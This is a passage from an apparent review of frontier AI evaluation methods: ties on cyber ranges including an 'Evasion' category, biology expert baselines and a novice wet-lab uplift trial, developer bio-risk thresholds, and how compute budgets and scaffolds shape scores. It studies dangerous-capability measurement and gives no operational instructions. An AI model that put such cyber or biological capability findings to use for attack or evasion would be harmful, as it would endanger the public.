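| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| Atomic, Network Attack Simulation | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Atomic, Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | 85% | 100% | 15 |
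| Atomic, Evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 |

The gap between the same two models ranges from zero points on Evasion to 100 points on Zero Energy, so someone who saw only one of those rows would misjudge how similar the models are.

GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% in Network Attack Simulation, so GPT-6 Astra's 6-point lead was the largest possible. The same is true of its 15-point lead in Vulnerability Research and Exploitation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt in both categories, so a later model can at best tie with it, however much better that model is.

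On Evasion, by contrast, both models scored just over half the maximum, so the test could have shown a large improvement, but it did not. Either GPT-6 Astra is no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, or these challenges do not measure the improvement.

According to the published totals, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two categories, so both unsolved challenges must be in Evasion, where it scored 52%. Its average on the remaining Evasion challenges was therefore 87% if the category has five challenges, or 65% if it has ten. The 52% may combine some challenges that the model nearly always solves with two that it never does, in which case fewer of the category's challenges help separate these models than the middling average suggests.

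If the tie in Evasion does reflect equal skill, GPT-6 Astra's large advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy range might be smaller on a network with an active security team. Nobody was monitoring the Zero Energy network, so avoiding detection mattered less there.

Both models also scored zero on FrontierCyber's Elite challenges. These challenges use real products with no planted flaw, so a zero may mean that the models were too weak or that the target had no flaw to find. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Evaluators therefore could not rely on these labels to choose challenges that separate the leading models.

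Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", yet the model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, on every attempt. These findings can both be true because Irregular is referring to the hardest commercial products, while Zero Energy is a company network with good but incomplete protection. The difference shows how much OpenAI's Critical rating depends on what counts as a hardened target.

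### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

AISI reported another tie a week after the Zero Energy results, this time between models from different developers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and Mythos 5 is a closed model that Anthropic released in June.

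AISI made the comparison to track how many months open models trail closed ones. That delay gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. AISI uses Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June 2026, and notes that it is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and released its weights in November, five months after. AISI concludes that its July estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap has broadly held.

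Three ranges are little evidence that two models are comparable at attacking networks in general. Even if one model had done better on all three, a sign test, which counts only how often each model comes out ahead, would give a p-value of 0.25, so three ranges could not have shown a significant difference by that method. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, which is how AISI had described Zero Energy the week before. When both models fail to complete a range, it distinguishes them only if one got further, so the case for calling them comparable depends on the easier ranges and on partial progress.

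AISI used the word before in its July study, which matched each open model with the closed models whose average results were closest. The study did not set a margin within which two models would count as equal. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks. When AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a token limit 20 times as high, the matches stayed the same.

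On the range The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than the one it had matched on short tasks. AISI treated the ranges as weaker evidence because it had so few of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. By the same reasoning, the match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three ranges doesn't establish that they would match on short tasks.

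The estimated delay is more robust than the tie. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were really somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 and closer to Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, the gap would be about six months, still within AISI's range. The same error would matter more to someone deciding which of the two models needed stricter controls.

An open model's score may also understate what people can eventually do with it. In July, AISI said that its setup probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on such data, whereas Anthropic controls what users can do with Mythos 5. Two models that tie in AISI's tests may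 therefore differ in capability later.

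## Biology tests on which models pass the expert baseline

AISI could let a model attack the simulated Zero Energy network from start to finish, but no evaluator can safely let a model help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Biology evaluators therefore mostly ask models questions about laboratory work and compare their scores with those of human specialists. The best models now score well above the specialists and often about the same as each other.

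### What the expert baseline is for

An expert baseline is the score that qualified people get on the same kind of questions. It helps readers interpret a model's score, such as 52% on a set of virology questions, by indicating how hard the questions are. Comparing models with experts is also relevant to the main worry about biology, which is that a model could supply the specialist advice that a malicious novice lacks.

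A model above the baseline picks the right answer more often than a typical specialist. It has not necessarily beaten the best specialists, because the baseline is usually an average or a median. The score also does not show that someone following the model's advice would succeed in a laboratory, where they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models have quickly saturated all the publicly described biology benchmarks, including those focused on practical laboratory skills, and that it is hard to tell what this implies for real risk.

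AISI published its baselines in its trends report of December 2025.

| AISI test | Expert score | When a model first passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting experiments, in text | 44% (biology), 38% (chemistry) | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 |

The two main question sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions, and the experts had PhDs or equivalent experience. By the end of 2025, the best models scored about 61% in biology, up to 60% higher than the experts. In troubleshooting, the best models scored about 83%, almost 90% above the biology baseline, and every frontier model AISI tested beat the experts.

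These relative leads are hard to compare across tests because the largest possible lead depends on the experts' score. A perfect model would lead by 163% on a test where experts score 38%, but by only 56% on the image task, where they score 64%. Two models that are both "above the expert baseline" may also have very different scores.

AISI also had models write laboratory protocols, which AI judges marked out of 10. A score below 5 meant that the protocol lacked something essential. AISI checked the scoring by carrying out selected protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Designing a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) is closer to a whole job. Models could find the right sequences for one but struggled to put them together, even though they had by then been ahead of the experts on the biology questions for well over a year.

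### The Virology Capabilities Test and its successors

The best-known expert comparison is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields.

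Newer models have since surpassed that result. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio reports a margin of 0.3 points, which reflects variation between repeated attempts at the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of virology problems in general, the standard confidence interval is about 5 points in each direction.

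SecureBio has since added tests that it keeps private. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores on three of them and on a revised Virology Capabilities Test for 13 open-weight models, including Reflection's own Beam. Reflection ran these tests itself, although a third party wrote them.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best score | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
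| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 61% | 60% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% | 47.9% |

On the Human Pathogen test, the top five models scored between 60% and 61%. Each model attempted the 100 questions three times, so the gap between first and fifth place was three answers out of 300. If the questions are a sample from a larger field, the confidence interval for the difference between two such scores is about ±14 points. All 13 models scored well above the expert baseline, including the weakest at 48.3%, so the baseline doesn't separate them either.

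Beam and Kimi K3 tied on that test, but Kimi K3 led by 11 points on the Molecular Biology test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge. With 200 questions, that gap is barely statistically significant. Models that score equally on questions about dangerous pathogens may therefore still differ in their skill at the laboratory methods needed to work with those pathogens. Kimi K3's 59.3% is also above the 56.2% that SecureBio measured in April for GPT-5.5, a closed model, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

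SecureBio also tests models as agents. In one test, a model uses software to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could reassemble. Reflection AI found that three models succeeded on every attempt, while Beam succeeded on 82% of attempts and came eleventh. But 11 of the 13 models, including Beam, solved all ten tasks at least once in three attempts, so they would tie at 100% if one success were enough to count a task as solved.

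Refusals can produce ties in biology too. On World-Class Biology, a test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions and scored 63.2% on the rest. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 53%, the same as GPT-5.5's. Leaving refusals out makes scores harder to compare, because models refuse different questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of the test.

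### Where the ceiling lies

The tie at about 60% on the Human Pathogen test looks like stagnation, because the scores are about 40 points below the maximum. It would be saturation if flaws in the test kept any model from scoring much higher. The expert baseline doesn't show which it is, because it measures how a typical specialist scores, not the highest score achievable.

The scoring method makes low scores more likely for everyone. Each question on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker earns credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no others. Suppose a question has seven statements and an expert judges each correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only 21% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time gets the whole question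 right 52% of the time. These scores are close to those of the experts and GPT-5.5, respectively, on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a large gap in scores may come from a moderate gap in accuracy per statement.

The same rule magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong about one statement in 20, about 30% of seven-statement questions would contain at least one mistake, and a model that judged every statement correctly would score about 70%. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions, so the real error rate may be much lower. But an expert who scores 22% in their own field has disagreed with the key on 78% of the questions. Some of those disagreements may come from mistakes in the key rather than mistakes by the expert, and the score doesn't show which.

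GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on an earlier version of the Human Pathogen test, so that version's ceiling was at least that high. To find the current version's ceiling, specialists would have to re-examine the questions that all the leading models get wrong.

Percentiles against experts are less reliable when each expert answers only a few questions. Experts usually answer small sets from their own field, so a few of them can score very high or very low by chance. SecureBio puts GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on World-Class Biology, even though one expert, who answered only two questions, scored higher.

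An analysis of individual questions suggests that the top models still differ. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a set of hard tasks still separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

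### A trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can test more directly whether models help people by giving some novices access to a model and comparing them with novices who have none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers used a virus that serves as a laboratory tool. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

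Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times as high.

The trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power (a 90% chance of finding a significant difference). But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, power was about 36% for a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and 73% for a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The trial found no significant difference,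 but this does not show that the models gave no help.

Other outcomes suggest the models gave some help. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the model group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and found the model group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps.

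Models that outscored experts on tests may have helped novices so little because experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Participants who used the models more were not more likely to succeed at growing cells. In its own studies of novices, AISI found that those who used a model more were more likely to succeed, although more motivated people may both use models more and succeed more often.

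Helping someone write a plan is easier than helping them carry it out. AISI reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the work, so the two results don't contradict each other. A developer could therefore cite a large benefit or none, depending on which stage it chose to test.

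A trial like this is too slow and costly to repeat for every new model. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 paid hours in total. Two developers released new models during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The trial also could not have ranked the models, because participants could switch between them. A trial would need about 400 people per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a 6.6% success rate from one with twice the odds of success.

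### Measuring the route to harm

Some researchers think evaluators should focus less on scores and more on how a model changes what a particular person can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes each harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's skills and resources as a ladder up to it, to which a model adds rungs. A model becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. The same model may matter little to a novice without a laboratory but a great deal to a trained team that lacks one skill.

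On this view, an evaluation should specify the outcome and the actor, measure which obstacle the model removes and how much it changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved, and record which obstacles remain. Such an evaluation could distinguish two models that tie on virology questions, for instance if only one can guide a beginner through a failed experiment.

Such measurements are harder to repeat and compare because they depend on who takes part, how well those people use the model and how much time they have. Participants who have done the task once also can't serve as novices again. CSIS itself accepts that safe tests cannot fully reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises. A question set is much easier to reuse, and Reflection AI gave all 13 models the same questions under nearly the same conditions.

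Reflection's own small trial illustrates the difficulty. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A single expert scored the plans, using a rubric that several specialists had helped write. The median score was zero in both groups, and the average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

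Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The tied medians support this for the typical participant, but they show only that the task was too hard for most participants with either model, and the trial had no group without a model for comparison. Because one success could be catastrophic, if one in ten novices could get as far as the person who scored 56, that would matter more than nine scores of zero. With ten people per group, the trial can't show whether that score was a fluke or whether Kimi K3 is the more dangerous model.

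### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic relies heavily on exercises with people to judge how dangerous its models are in biology. It has two thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

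In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios with the model's help. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Like METR's time horizons, this measure expresses ability as human time, but it relies on the graders' estimates.

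The evidence against crossing the threshold was that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and that Mythos 5.2 still made frequent errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising which technical details mattered.

Critics mainly complain that outsiders can't easily check such a judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, changing the participants could affect the result as much as changing the model. The critique also objects that Anthropic had not asked any third party to verify its claims about CB-2.

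Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI developers' safety documents, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold. But he wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it, and he is not convinced that the method would catch a step change in advance. His doubt has some basis, because if every model stays at 3 or below until one overcomes the errors of judgement that hold them all back, the feasibility scores will give as little warning as the solve rates on Zero Energy did. The estimates of time saved did rise between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic would have to decide how large a rise calls for action.

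*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers make that decision beforehand. With a single final threshold, any missing skill is a reason to say that a model has not crossed it. With intermediate levels, partial evidence would trigger extra precautions, and a developer would have to justify not taking them. But the proposal requires measurements precise enough to show whether a model is above or below a level. An estimate of 15 days from a small group of graders may not be precise enough, and the question sets that evaluators can repeat cheaply do not measure the judgement that CB-2 is about.

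## Ceilings set by compute budgets and scaffolds

In the biology tests, the questions and answer keys limit how high a model can score. When a model works as an agent, the evaluator's settings can lower that limit further. The two settings that matter most are the compute budget, usually a cap on tokens or steps, and the scaffold.

### How a budget can produce a tie

Suppose two models attempt 60 short tasks and 40 long ones. Both solve every short task within 1 million tokens. The first would also solve 30 of the long tasks, using 5 to 20 million tokens on each, while the second would fail them all however long it ran. If the evaluator stops every run at 2 million tokens, both models score 60%. If the limit is 20 million, the first scores 90% and the second still scores 60%. The first model's 60% ceiling therefore comes from the token budget, not the tasks.

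A smaller budget could also have produced ties on The Last Ones. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 summary of its research on budgets, reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 20 million, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have tied with every weaker model at zero full solves. Counting completed steps would not always have separated the models either. GLM-5.2 fell behind Claude Opus 4.6 just after step 11, so those two would have tied if the budget had ended the runs there.

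A tight budget can also separate models that would otherwise tie. On AISI's six longest narrow cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's perfect score only once AISI lifted its cap of 2.5 million tokens. Both models could do all six tasks, but GPT-5.5 used tokens less efficiently.

### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rise with larger compute budgets, using 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of the models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They reused AISI's earlier results for two cyber benchmarks, The Last Ones and a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges.

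All the models ran in simple, similar scaffolds that summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long for the context window. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, the models could submit more than one answer, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the compute budget above the highest level that published evaluations typically use.

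| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
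| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains warrant some caution. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so a larger budget also allowed more guesses. The gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but less so for someone asking an expert question.

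On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the attack.

### What "25%" means

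AISI's summary gives a larger figure than any in the table. It says that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and that maths and academic tasks gained about 22%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported this as a rise in success rates of "up to 25 percent". Neither account specifies whether the figures are percentage points or relative increases.

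The percentage gains in the summary are almost certainly relative. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report that the average score rose 11.7 points, to 62.5%, between 1 million and 10 million tokens. That is a relative increase of 23%, close to the summary's figure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose 11.9 points in total between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so it can't have risen 22 points over part of that range.

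The paper doesn't report the same comparison for the software benchmarks, but their averages at the highest budgets were about 66% and 67%. A 25% relative increase to those levels would be about 13 points. Most of that would come from budgets that some published evaluations already allow, since larger budgets added only 1.3 and 0.3 points.

### Longer tasks and newer models

To see why budgets matter more for some tasks than others, AISI compared human task time with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task. The comparison covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Tokens rose roughly as a power of human time:

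tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than that ratio implies, so they are best read as loose orders of magnitude.

A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that would separate the leading models. But a larger budget won't prevent every failure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar power law for mathematics problems, mostly with exponents below 1. It also found that models' success rates fell steeply as human time rose, and concluded that unreliability limited the models more than the effort each success required.

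AISI says in its summary that newer models gain more from extra compute, but the evidence is strong only in cyber security and uneven elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues correlated models' release dates with how fast their scores rose as the compute budget grew. The rank correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag challenges, 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and 0.20 or less on the other three benchmarks they checked.

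AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' 80% cyber time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

A new model's score may therefore be closer to an older model's at a low compute budget than at a high one. So a tie at a low budget is weak evidence that the new model adds no cyber risk, unless the tie persists as the budget grows.

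Scores also depend on how an evaluator divides the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that one long attempt succeeded 42% of the time, while ten attempts sharing the same total budget produced at least one success 61% of the time. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, so splitting it can also narrow the gap between generations.

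### The case for a fixed budget

A single long run is often cheap, but a full evaluation can cost thousands of dollars per model. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model. Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points, so every further gain of that size requires doubling the budget again. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while rapid model releases leave less time to run them.

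The second argument is comparability. AISI caps its time horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI system for cyber security, similarly argues that a model's best result over several long attempts doesn't belong on the same scale as another model's result from one attempt at a fixed budget.

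However, evaluators can often get a score for a smaller budget from a longer run by checking what the model had achieved when it reached that budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this method to show how security agents' success changes with the money spent. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way with the smaller budget, which is reasonable in that study because the agents didn't know their budgets. A model that knew its budget was small might take a more direct approach.

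A limit can also reflect what an attacker would spend. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for most runs to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra spending goes to runs that will never succeed.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, each success would take on average 40 million tokens in short runs and about 167 million in long ones, so an attacker who could restart freely would do better with short runs. That changes if the 5% comes from a few easy targets, because repeated short runs might never break into the others.

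No single budget represents every attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low budgets show what people with few resources could do, and high budgets what a well-funded group could do. They recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. A tie at only one budget supports a claim about attackers who would use that budget, but not about those who would use a larger one.

### Scaffolds and the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

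The best public evidence on scaffolds comes from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. It doesn't test a dangerous capability, but its maintainers publish each submission's result on all 500 tasks, so outsiders can examine the ties. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) does this for 134 submissions from 2023 to 2025.

The top two submissions each solved 396 tasks. Both solved the same 378, and each solved 18 that the other did not. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on the remaining 164.

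Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare neighbouring submissions among the top thirty. The test uses only the tasks on which two submissions got different results, and checks whether one submission won significantly more of them. They found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. A typical pair differed on 61 tasks, with a net lead of one, when a lead of about 17 would have been needed for significance.

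The test can detect larger differences. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and submissions of much more varied strength, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Liu and colleagues also removed tasks that didn't distinguish the top twenty. This widened the spread of the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still separated none of the pairs, because tasks on which both submissions agree don't affect its result.

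Scaffolds changed scores by more than the entire spread of the top thirty. In the most extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range for models that appeared in at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points, but some of that was not due to the scaffold, since repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from 64.9% in a minimal scaffold to 72.7% in its developer's own.

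A scaffold can also push models towards a tie at the low end of a test's scores. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, ran two models in a neutral scaffold and in their developers' own scaffolds. Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.7% in the neutral scaffold and 16.7% in its developer's, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 0% and 13.3%. Someone who saw only the neutral results might conclude that neither model could find such vulnerabilities.

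### Separating the model from the scaffold

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, uses item response theory to estimate how much of an agent's ability comes from each part. The model is "explanatory" because it splits ability into components:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

Here p is the probability of solving a task. The pair term captures how much better or worse a model does in a particular scaffold than their separate effects predict. It also includes random variation and unrecorded differences, such as the number of attempts allowed. The table shows how much each component contributes to the variance in ability.

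| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, making it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The overlapping runs include only models tested in several scaffolds and scaffolds tested with several models. SWE-bench Verified has so few of these that the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so the estimates are not causal.

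Bulut concludes that the choice of model matters far more than the scaffold. That is true across a leaderboard with both weak and strong models, but the best models are much closer to each other in performance. On Terminal-Bench, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the success rate on a task from 50% to about 62%. That advantage could easily create or hide a tie between two leading models.

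Researchers disagree about whether the best scaffold is the same for every model. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect, which implies that it is. Liu and colleagues found significant departures from that pattern in six of nine comparisons. For example, a scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best score among the overlapping runs, 53%, but GPT-4o scored 26% with it and 38–39% with two other scaffolds.

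Bulut found that the departures were real but mostly small. A model's and a scaffold's results in other runs predicted their combined score to within 4 to 7 points on average. An error of 7 points is nearly as large as the 8.8-point spread among the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, so evaluators can't use such predictions to rank the leaders.

Bulut recommends testing every new model in a fixed reference scaffold. Terminal-Bench's is Terminus 2, and models' scores in it correlated at 0.95 with their effects estimated from other scaffolds. A fixed scaffold makes comparisons fairer, but an attacker would look for the one that worked best. If two models tie in the reference scaffold, an evaluator still needs to try each in a scaffold suited to it before concluding that they are equally dangerous.

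### Which evaluations disclose enough

To judge a tie, a reader needs to know the budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts, but most publications omit at least one of these. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 42 of them and no number of attempts per task in 34.

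AISI's results on The Last Ones meet all three conditions. AISI published the 100-million-token limit, the type of agent and its tools, and the number of attempts, along with curves showing progress at smaller budgets. It also states the token cap for its cyber time horizons and describes the scaffold as simple.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath results are nearly as clear. Epoch AI ran models in its own scaffold with a budget of 1 million tokens, but it usually made one attempt per problem, so a reader can't tell how much a model's score would vary between attempts. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the scaffold and requires five attempts per task, but it limits time instead of tokens, so a model on faster hardware can do more work before the limit.

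Developers' announcements are often less informative. McFadyen and colleagues found no stated token limit, time limit or number of attempts for the Terminal-Bench scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 and Google published with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a tie between those scores reflects the models or the test conditions.

SWE-bench Verified has task-by-task results that anyone can use to test whether two submissions differ, but Liu and colleagues could not attribute 54% of the submissions to a single model and scaffold. The task results also need checking, because Bulut found two runs whose files did not match their reported scores. One run's files listed every task as unsolved, although its reported score was 69.6%.

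## CAISI's common scale for models and tasks

CAISI keeps budgets and scaffolds the same, as far as it can, for every model it tests. It combines the results of many tests into one estimate of ability per model. Two models that tie on one test may be far apart on this scale, because other tests also contribute to the estimates.

CAISI uses the scale in its evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used it to place the model about eight months behind the best US models, a figure that other estimates contradict. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, also used the scale and gave standard errors for each test.

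### How CAISI fits the scale

In May, CAISI fitted the one-parameter IRT model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. In July, it fitted the model to the results of 35 AI models on nine current benchmarks and six older ones that it keeps in the calculation, such as Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam.

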